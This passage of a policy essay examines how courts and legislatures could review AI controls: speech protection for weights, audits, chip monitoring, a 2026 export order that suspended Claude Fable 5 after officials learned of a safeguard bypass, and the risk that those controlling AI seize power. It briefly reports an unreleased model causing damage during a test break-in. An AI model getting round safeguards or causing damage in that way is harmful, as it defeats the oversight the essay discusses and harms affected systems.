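
Supporters of a ban have one strong precedent. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the German parliament brought forward the closure of the country's nuclear power stations, and the operators sued. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court held that parliament could do this even without new findings about the danger of German reactors, because a legislature may reconsider how much risk the public should bear. The judges objected mainly to the lack of compensation for some losses, and the government later agreed to pay the operators about 2.4 billion euros.

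So a parliament may close an industry without proving that a catastrophe is probable. The nuclear precedent has limits, though, because reactor accidents had already happened, engineers understood their causes, and other power stations could replace the electricity. The operators also relied on property rights, not on freedom of research. If judges instead applied the stricter pharmacy standard, a permanent ban would fail on the evidence available at the end of 2026. A ban for a year or two would have a much better chance in Germany if it came with compensation and a duty to publish what officials learned in the meantime.

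Some campaigners would rather have a judge impose the ban. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX group in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The groups sued under California's unfair competition law, citing cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings. A judge who granted this would be deciding how much risk society should accept, a question the German judges left to parliament. A later legislature would also find it harder to revise a court's reading of a general statute than to let a moratorium expire.

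### Weights, papers and code as speech

In the 1990s, American courts began to consider whether computer code is speech, at a time when export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never took place.

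Other courts took a middle course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code can be speech but allowed the state to regulate what the code does, if the harm is "real, not merely conjectural". A year later the Second Circuit upheld an order against the publisher Eric Corley, who had posted a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges reasoned that the program made a computer act with hardly any human decision in between.

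Model weights resemble Corley's program more than Bernstein's. Mathematicians learn from reading source code, but nobody learns much from reading billions of numbers. A court that followed *Junger* and *Corley* could accept a ban on releasing the weights of a model that tests had shown to be dangerous. The challenger would propose staged release or access through the developer's servers instead, and would point to any public model with the same abilities. The government would need test results showing a danger that public models do not already pose.

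A research paper has much stronger protection. In another encryption case, the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a printed book on cryptography but not a disk containing the same source code. The distinction reflects a real difference between what people read and what machines run, though many programmers found it absurd. A ban on publishing research into more powerful AI would restrict writing that people read, like Karn's book, and American courts demand extraordinary evidence for such restraints. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere. An algorithm that several laboratories are about to discover would be just as hard to keep secret, so even a court that accepted the danger might conclude that the ban would not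 work.

### Audits and monitoring

Audits and incident reports are the easiest of the six measures to defend, but they can still be challenged in court. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that when a government makes a company publish information, it is regulating the company's speech, so the outcome can depend on how strictly a court applies the First Amendment. In the first significant test, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took trade secrets without compensation.

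The district court refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law (AB 2013). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reports that the court treated the disclosure as commercial speech, which the state may regulate more freely, because the information helps people decide whether to use a product. California repeated the point on appeal, calling the law "classic commercial speech" in a filing quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Meanwhile, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

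Laws that require companies to assess risks may be more vulnerable in court than laws that require them to report data. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess how their products might harm children, because it compelled them to express opinions on a disputed subject. A legislature can reduce this danger by asking for facts, such as test results and incidents, and by having companies report them confidentially to a regulator instead of publishing them.

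Monitoring chips and data centres restricts business and some commercial secrecy. A challenger would propose spot checks as a less restrictive alternative, and the government could reply that spot checks might miss a short training run. The monitoring should pass if officials count hardware and record who uses large amounts of it. It becomes much harder to defend if they inspect what customers are computing, since ordinary companies, hospitals and newspapers rent the same machines.

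European rulings on the monitoring of people differ. In 2006, the German Constitutional Court held that police could search data for hidden terrorists only if facts showed a concrete danger. The record of the search that led to the case supported this limit. Police in North Rhine-Westphalia collected about 5.2 million data sets and narrowed them to some 11,000, but as far as the judges could tell, the nationwide search did not find any hidden terrorists.

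The European Court of Human Rights was more permissive in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the bulk interception programmes that Edward Snowden had revealed. It held that a state may intercept communications in bulk without suspecting anyone, because the purpose is to discover unknown threats, but that it must have safeguards at every stage. The court found that Britain had violated the right to privacy because a minister rather than an independent body had approved the warrants, the applications had not described the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and nobody had to approve in advance the terms linked to a particular person.

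A government could use the Strasbourg ruling to defend searching foreign communications for signs of an illegal training project, but it could not easily defend watching every programmer. As long as dangerous systems require large data centres, officials have a milder means, because they can find the hardware without reading anybody's messages. If such systems no longer needed large data centres, necessity would be easier to show, but the surveillance would cover an enormous number of people, and the German judges found the intrusion too great even for a search limited to young men of one religion.

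The results in the following table are inferences from these judgments. Weights and research have separate rows because courts would treat them very differently. All the measures share the legitimate aim of preventing mass harm.

| Measure | Suitability | Necessity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and incident reports | Passes if auditors get real access | Passes, because voluntary audits have left gaps | Passes, with protection for trade secrets |
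| Licence above a compute threshold | Passes if the regulator can revise the threshold | Probably passes, because models can escape before release | Passes with short deadlines, reasons and an appeal |
| Pause or ban on training beyond a set capability | Doubtful if training can move abroad | Doubtful while tests during training work | A temporary ban may pass, but a permanent one probably fails on present evidence |
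| Ban on publishing weights | Passes unless equal models are already public | Passes only for models that tests show to be dangerous | Passes if narrow |
| Ban on publishing research | Weak, because others can rediscover the result | Fails if it covers a whole field | Fails, except for details that lead directly to mass harm |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Passes for large runs, less so as algorithms improve | Passes if officials do not read content | Passes |
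| Monitoring of persons | Doubtful | Fails while hardware checks and targeted investigations can do the job | Fails |

### The laws in force

None of the main AI laws in force requires a licence. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, protect it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

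The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can inspect a model and, where it finds serious and substantiated concerns, demand that the developer reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Judges may therefore examine the Commission's reasoning in full, but the developer has to bring the case.

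California and New York require less of developers. California's 2025 law makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. New York's legislature had passed a version that banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. In both states the attorney general must sue to obtain a penalty, so a judge hears the evidence before a company has to pay.

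Congress may replace these state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring states from regulating model development for three years. A more drastic bill, proposed after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Whether this power would survive judicial review depends on details such as who must prove the danger and how soon a judge sees the order.

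The White House Accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, is voluntary, so a company that breaks it commits no offence and pays no fine. Because it is voluntary, it also restricts nobody's rights, and a court has nothing to review.

### Who switched off Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government came closer to banning an AI model than any of these laws allows. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order that day to deny two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not cover American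 users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), so it turned both models off for everyone.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, that the technique exposed a few minor flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government published no reasons to check its claims against. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends private letters telling companies they need an export licence, usually for sales to particular buyers. No earlier letter had covered all foreigners everywhere.

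Its legal basis was also doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but applied to people of every nationality. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who types a question into a chatbot never sees the model's weights or code. The government could answer that a rival can train its own model on many of a chatbot's replies. The Harvard essay considers this argument weak because, under existing rules, merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

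The order does badly under the four steps too. National security is a legitimate aim, but an American criminal could have used the same technique, and the British judges raised this objection in Belmarsh. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Necessity is less clear. The government withdrew the order on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. A challenger would argue that officials could have asked for the safeguards first, while the government could reply that Anthropic added them because of the order.

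No judge had ruled on any of this when the order ended. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the restrictions a week later. They lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

An earlier dispute did reach judgment, and two courts disagreed. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. In late February and early March 2026, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from using its products. The government objected to a developer's limits rather than a lack of them, so this was not preventive AI control in the usual sense, but it shows how American judges review a claim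 that an AI company threatens national security.

In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that the government's whole justification for its three measures was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them. The government had first argued that Anthropic could reach into its models after delivery, but dropped the point because the company had no such access. The judge wrote that invoking national security is not a "blank check", and found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

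A month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel measure under a different law by two votes to one. That law let the department act only if no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available, a condition close to the necessity step of proportionality. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing that the department could simply have stopped buying the product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority accepted the department's wish for a clean break, reasoning that checking each use of Claude separately would have been slow and uncertain. It also held that a hearing after the department had acted was enough.

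The judges did not think Anthropic had bad motives. According to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), they said the question under this law was what the company did, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that officials could now punish any supplier that enforced a contract term they disliked. Her worry has some basis, since the law also covers a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

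Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thinks the dispute could not have happened this way in Europe. The AI Act requires more procedure, but it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not control how a European army chose its suppliers.

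### Why review fails

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to judicial review. A company can hardly answer a letter that gives no reasons, and its customers may not know that the letter exists. An informal request leaves even less to challenge, because a court cannot easily strike it down. The government made such a request when it asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics group has sued for documents about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models.

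Congress has limited judicial review of export controls. The 1979 statute exempted the Commerce Department from the ordinary rules on judicial review, which made its decisions nearly impossible to challenge, according to the National Academies. The 2018 statute that replaced it contains a similar exemption. Moloney (2025) finds that the department's blacklist of foreign buyers lacks transparency and full judicial review. The Ninth Circuit held in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a dispute over design files for 3D-printed guns, that Congress had barred review of the export rules altogether. Companies can usually still argue that an order breaches the constitution or that no statute authorises it, but those claims are harder to win.

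Courts may rule only after a measure has been in force for months, or after it has ended. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's measure while the case continued, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial harm against the needs of a military at war, according to MeriTalk. The measure had therefore been in force for more than six months when the court ruled. When a short order ends before any ruling, the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over export licences because the State Department had just abandoned its policy, and also cancelled the lower court's judgment. After changing the rules, the government made the same argument before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), another case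 about gun files.

Judges also lack technical training, which encourages them to trust officials, but this obstacle may be smaller than it looks. The California judge could establish that Anthropic was unable to alter a language model inside a classified system without understanding how the model works, because she had a written record and an opponent who knew the subject. Donohue (2026) finds that American courts have become less willing to defer on national security matters. When the State Department declared in 2025 that controls on cross-border trade were foreign affairs and therefore exempt from some of the usual procedures, lawyers told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that judges would decide that for themselves.

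### Making review possible

An expiry date forces a government to ask for its powers again, but does not ensure that anyone examines the request closely. The British detention law needed regular renewal, and Parliament renewed it in 2003 and 2004. Konstantin Päts renewed his own emergency in Estonia for years. Renewal is more useful when a parliament votes on new evidence and an independent reviewer's report, and when the measure lapses if there is no vote. A legislature could make an order sent by private letter, like the one to Anthropic, expire after two weeks unless the department published its reasons or obtained a judge's approval.

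Very short limits would bring back the problem of orders that expire before a court rules. American courts already make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", provided the same party is likely to face the same treatment again. A statute could expressly allow a developer to continue its case after the government withdraws an order.

Security-cleared advocates help when the evidence really is secret. Britain appoints lawyers who may see it and argue against the government on behalf of the excluded person. They normally cannot discuss it with him afterwards, which makes it hard to find an innocent explanation only he could give. In a case brought by some of the Belmarsh detainees, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that the system was fair only if each man knew enough of the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions. Meeting that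 standard should be easier in AI cases. The government may need to hide how it learned of a weakness, but it can usually describe the weakness to the developer, who must know about it to repair it.

The burden of proof matters most where the evidence is thin, as it is for most forecasts about AI. A legislature could place the burden on a developer seeking a licence, as American law does for new drugs, because the developer knows its own precautions and can start work once it has shown them. The state should carry the burden for a ban on training or publication, since no amount of care by the developer would lift the restriction. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court required a censor who wanted to stop a film to go to court within a short fixed period and prove his case, so that the exhibitor did not have to sue. The panel that ruled for Bernstein objected that the encryption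 rules lacked these safeguards. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence about Fable 5 within days of sending the letter.

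## Who would restrain the people who control AI?

Deadlines, security-cleared advocates and a burden of proof restrain a government only if it obeys its courts. A worldwide ban on AI training would need a body more powerful than an ordinary regulator, able to inspect every large data centre and stop forbidden work there. Popper asked how institutions can limit the damage that bad rulers do, and his question applies to the people who run that body as well as to the companies it polices.

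### Naming an enemy, naming an activity

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman argue that a democracy cannot decide democratically who its enemies are. If the suspected enemies can vote on their own exclusion, they may defeat it. If they can't, somebody excluded them before the vote. So the decision about who belongs has to come from outside democratic procedure. Sandrine Baume's chapter on Kelsen's critique of militant democracy quotes them as finding "an irreducible element of arbitrariness" in that decision. Whoever makes it can then exclude one rival after another.

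Baume takes the danger of abuse seriously, citing the Berufsverbot, a West German policy that kept people with far-left sympathies out of the civil service and, in her view, did not clearly protect democratic institutions. Nitzschner suggests that Rijpkema's and Kirshner's theories may leave less room for arbitrary decisions than Loewenstein's did, because they limit how far the state may go as well as when it may act. *Neo-militant Democracy and (Un)fulfilled Destination of Consolidated Democracies?*, a study of the six founding states of the European Union after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, also offers some evidence against the critics, rejecting their hypothesis about what happens when a state restricts political actors. But those six states had competitive elections and working courts, which a worldwide AI regime would lack.

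The objection is weaker when a law restricts an activity instead of a group. A ban on training runs above a compute threshold excludes nobody from politics. Developers can still vote on it, campaign against it and help to repeal it, so the circularity that critics describe does not arise.

Officials would still have to revise the threshold and decide whether the army's own laboratory needs a licence. A ban based on dangerous capabilities would give them even more discretion, because they would choose the tests. *Citizens as Militant Democrats* discusses a long-standing charge that militant democracy is elitist and uncomfortably similar to technocracy, or government by experts. That charge fits an expert licensing board quite well. Parliament could write the threshold and the exceptions into the statute, but it would have to pass a new law whenever the technology changed.

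Officials can also apply a neutrally worded law unfairly. The law on supply-chain risks named no company, yet a California judge found that officials had used their powers to punish Anthropic for criticising them.

The problem of the list of voters returns at the world level, because no electorate covers the whole world. If the United States and China agreed on a ban and enforced it everywhere, a developer in Brazil would have had no vote on the ban and could not vote out the people who enforced it. Brazil could join by treaty, and its own parliament could then approve the ban. But when a ban works only if every country takes part, the countries enforcing it have a strong reason to coerce any that refuse.

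### Small steps that people can reverse

Popper distrusted large political plans and gave his reasons in a 1940 lecture, which the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprints in full in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. Popper's "Utopian engineer" designs an ideal society and then rebuilds the existing one to match, while his "piecemeal engineer" looks for the worst present evils and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the arbitration courts. If a small reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can correct it. If everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

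Popper also thought that Utopian plans tend towards dictatorship. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time, so the planner has to ignore complaints. Because he ignores the reasonable ones too, he cannot find out whether his measures work. He will probably die before the work is finished, and his successors may want something else.

A worldwide AI ban is not obviously Utopian in this sense, because it would target one definite danger and one kind of activity. In the same lecture, Popper said that institutions to prevent international crime (armed aggression and blackmail) were "not even a very difficult problem". In a later interview, *Popper on Kantian Concept of War on War*, he asked how governments and oppositions could remain content while hydrogen bombs circulated. He was willing to consider international action against a dangerous technology.

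The ban does worse on how easily people could correct it. Piecemeal reformers learn by watching results, but the absence of a catastrophe would not show whether the ban had prevented one or the danger had been imaginary. Officials could measure the costs and count the evasions, but the ban would stop some of the research that might show whether it was necessary. Companies that depended on the inspectors' permission would hesitate to criticise them. A worldwide ban would also be harder to repeal than a national law, because a government that left it would look as though it meant to build the forbidden system.

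Enforcement could also spread. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper expected large plans to have unforeseen effects that forced planners to improvise, which he called "unplanned planning". Because people do not behave as a plan requires, the planners end up trying to change the people. If a ban on data centres led developers to find algorithms that need fewer chips, the authorities might restrict the publication of algorithms, and then monitor the people who might invent them. Each extension would respond to a real evasion, so the authorities could end up monitoring researchers without anyone having intended it at the start.

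Popper's preference for reversible steps also counts against the companies. He regarded opening a new shop as a small social experiment. A company that trains and releases a far more capable AI system is experimenting on everyone at once, and may be unable to undo the result. So a Popperian cannot assume that inaction is the cautious option. The approach closest to his method would start with national audits and licences, move to inspections between states, and pause training for a fixed period only if the evidence required it.

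Even Popper found the distinction hard to apply to his own time. While he was writing *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, according to the encyclopedia. He later firmly opposed Soviet communism.

### Alexander's case for larger reforms

In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) argues that Popper offered a false choice between fixing one institution and rebuilding everything. Some problems are so intertwined that solving one makes another worse. Alexander wants reformers to tackle such problems together, without planning every detail of society as a Utopian would. He calls this multifaceted social engineering.

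He illustrates this with a fitness landscape, an idea from evolutionary biology. Each point in the landscape is a combination of policies, and its height is how well society does under them. A piecemeal reformer always walks uphill and so stops on the nearest hilltop, even if a much higher mountain stands across the valley. To reach the mountain, society may have to go downhill for a while. Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the Depression and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War.

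Alexander accepts Popper's conclusion about complete planning, but not his reason for it. Popper argued that planners lack the necessary knowledge because they lack experience, and Alexander replies that they could have tried to get that experience. Soviet planners did try. They used forecasts of deaths to tell funeral directors how many coffins to make, and the funeral directors had to make that number even if fewer people died. Factories that earned credit for using more raw material made chandeliers so heavy that the fixtures were at risk of pulling out of the ceiling.

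Supporters of an AI treaty can use Alexander's argument as a good reply to Popper, although he does not apply it to AI in that chapter. Controls on AI depend on one another in the way he describes. A pause in one country could do harm by itself, because training may move to a less careful country, but it could do good when combined with hardware inspections and an international agreement. Somebody who judged each measure separately might reject all of them.

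But crossing the valley makes sense only if people can get through it safely and end up better off. Roosevelt and Attlee could abandon reforms that failed, and voters could remove them from office, as British voters did with Attlee in 1951. The next government returned most of the steel industry to private owners. Alexander himself says that reforms must be feasible without demanding more sacrifice than people will accept, and that the New Deal and Attlee's reforms had enthusiastic support. A worldwide regime would need support in many countries, including some where nobody can vote against it.

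### Adding up two risks

Controls on AI could themselves lead to catastrophe. Whoever decides who may use the world's advanced chips could use that power to make their own rule permanent. Bostrom admitted that a tyrant could take over the surveillance system he proposed. People often compare a fast course that has a large risk of catastrophe with a slow course that is safer but delays the benefits. That comparison should also count the risk of permanent tyranny, which would be an irrevocable catastrophe too.

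The following figures are illustrative and nobody has measured them. Suppose that without strict controls the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent, and that a worldwide regime would cut it to 2 percent. If the regime adds a 4 percent chance of permanent tyranny, the total risk rises from 5 percent to 6 percent. If it adds only 1 percent, the total falls to 3 percent. The regime reduces the total as long as the risk of tyranny it adds is smaller than the 3 points it removes. (Adding the percentages assumes that both disasters cannot happen, which makes little difference when the numbers are this small.)

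How long the regime lasts may matter more than how strict it is. Suppose there is a 0.2 percent chance each year that someone takes permanent control of it. The risk is about 1 percent over five years and nearly 4 percent over twenty. If most of the safety benefit comes early, while researchers learn to control the systems, a regime worth having for five years could be harmful if it lasted twenty. An expiry date helps only if people obey it. The emergency that Päts declared in Estonia was supposed to last six months, but it was repeatedly extended.

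The calculation also depends on how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. Someone who considers it half as bad would count a 4 percent risk of tyranny as 2 percent, and would accept the regime at a total of 4 percent. Others think permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction because it might involve endless suffering, and they would accept much less added risk.

The original comparison left out the risk of tyranny without any regime. If there is already a 2 percent chance that a company or a government will use unrestricted AI to seize power, the total risk without the regime is 7 percent. A regime that removed this danger but carried its own 4 percent risk of tyranny would bring the total down to 6 percent, which changes the conclusion.

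These estimates cannot settle the matter, because anyone who distrusts estimates of extinction should distrust estimates of tyranny just as much. But they show that supporters of strict controls have to explain what would stop someone from capturing those controls, and that opponents have to say how likely a seizure of power is if nobody controls the technology.

### Howard's warning of 2023

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued against concentrated power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023. He was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them.

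Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a computer manufacturer can guarantee that nobody will use its machines for blackmail. So a regulator that insisted on safety would have to keep the models themselves away from the public. Employees of a few companies would have the full models, while everybody else would have a weaker version through a restricted service. If AI became as powerful as the regulators feared, that difference would be enormous. Ambitious people would steal the models or get into the companies and government departments that controlled them. A licensing board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology could itself become "the most powerful group in the world".

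Howard also thought the controls would fail unless they reached into people's homes, because gamers could pool their graphics cards over the internet to train a model. He quoted the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who had written that complete enforcement at the hardware level would mean policing people's personal computers, and that this would be ethically unacceptable. Howard wanted governments to regulate uses of AI instead. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and laboratories would have to secure equipment such as DNA printers.

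Howard wrote that developing a model could not be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against this, because an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage during a test. Howard also cited an estimate that transformative AI had a less than 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043, and concluded that there was plenty of time. Few people in the industry would now plan on that basis.

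Howard's worry about power has held up better. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for all their users after the Commerce Department sent one private letter. Yet power is also concentrated where there are no licences, because training a leading model costs far more than most companies and universities can pay. Howard proposed publishing models openly, which does spread power but also spreads any dangerous capability.

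### Judges in wartime

Governments would probably impose the strictest AI controls during an emergency, when judges have often been least willing to resist. In 1940 Britain's home secretary, Sir John Anderson, detained a man known as Robert Liversidge under a wartime regulation that applied if the minister had "reasonable cause to believe" that somebody had hostile associations. Liversidge sued and asked what the cause was. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords decided by four votes to one that Anderson did not have to say, as long as he honestly believed he had a reason. Lord Atkin, dissenting, accused his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive". Britain held the fascist leader Oswald Mosley under an amended version of the same regulation, so the power covered both the kind of enemy Loewenstein had in mind and a man whose detention the government would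 not explain.

In 1942 the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and sent them to camps. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, was convicted for refusing to leave. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), accepting the army's claim that it had no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle behind the ruling would lie about "like a loaded weapon", ready for any official who could plausibly claim an urgent need.

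Both countries later admitted the mistake. In 1979 a senior British judge, Lord Diplock, said that Atkin had been right. An American judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983, after researchers found that government lawyers had kept evidence from the Supreme Court that contradicted the army's claims. Congress apologised to the former prisoners in 1988. This was self-correction of a kind, but it took about forty years and was possible only because the emergencies ended and the courts survived, neither of which would happen under a permanent regime.

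The evidence in an AI case would also be harder to check than it was in 1944. Government lawyers then had reports from the FBI and the communications regulator that contradicted the army's claims. If only one agency could examine a dangerous model, no other office could contradict its findings.

### Enforcement without a court

No existing world court could review a worldwide AI regime. The International Court of Justice decides disputes only between states that have accepted its authority, so a company or a researcher cannot sue there. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, and the United States, China and Russia have not joined it.

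Sanctions against suspected terrorists show what happens without such a court. In October 2001 a committee of the United Nations Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people whose assets every state had to freeze. He received no evidence and had no hearing, and no international court could hear his complaint. He sued in the European Union, whose highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU could not carry out the order without respecting his right to defend himself. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal, and in 2012 it took Kadi off the list.

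Kadi's case is somewhat encouraging, because a regional court forced a world body to improve its procedure. But the court could act only because the EU had passed its own law to enforce the sanctions. If an international agency shut down data centres directly, or a powerful state did so by force, a local court would have no domestic order to annul.

The Security Council is a poor substitute for a judge, since each of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Some of those five are among the countries most likely to train dangerous systems, so the Council could act against a small state but not against them. Strong states may also act alone. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it held forbidden weapons, before United Nations inspectors had finished their work. American investigators later found no stockpiles. A government that bombed a suspected data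 centre, as Yudkowsky has suggested it might have to, could make the same mistake without answering to any court.

### Chips, inspectors and rivals

Supporters of strict controls reply that inspectors could count chips and visit data centres without watching people at all. Shavit, whom Howard quoted, designed such a scheme in 2023. Specialised chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, developers would keep evidence of how they had trained it, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against that evidence. The scheme would leave personal computers alone and let developers keep their data and models confidential.

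Whether governments can monitor chips instead of people depends on whether a dangerous model needs a large number of specialised chips. Howard thought it would not, but so far the evidence is mostly against him. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model on machines spread over three continents, but it used professional data-centre chips, and the model was far smaller than the leading ones. If better algorithms remove the need for so many specialised chips, governments will face pressure to monitor people after all. A treaty could bar inspectors from searching private computers without a new agreement. This would not stop a determined government, but it would prevent the slow expansion that Popper feared.

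The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker than it looks. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can control the uranium without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips serve their many legitimate users directly, so inspectors who need to know what each chip is doing have to watch those users too.

Mutual verification between states would avoid a single world authority. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Each side could check the other without handing its security to a third party. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, which shows that such agreements can fail. It also shows that a state can leave one, which is an advantage by Popper's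 preference for steps that people can reverse.

Such inspections protect states from each other but do little to protect citizens from their own governments. Two governments could honestly verify that no company was training a forbidden model while each built one for itself. An agreement would have to cover military laboratories too, and each country would still need courts, a free press and elections to check its own officials.

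Leaving AI with a few companies has its own dangers. Voters can dismiss a president but not a chief executive, and a company can decide what outsiders may see, as OpenAI did when it limited the investigation of its models' break-in to one week. But a company has rivals and cannot lawfully imprison its critics, so its power is less dangerous than a government's in some respects. The worst arrangement would combine the two, for instance by moving all advanced development into one laboratory under one government. If several companies keep the models, a separate agency inspects them and courts impose the penalties, anyone who wants to seize control has to capture the companies, the agency and the courts.
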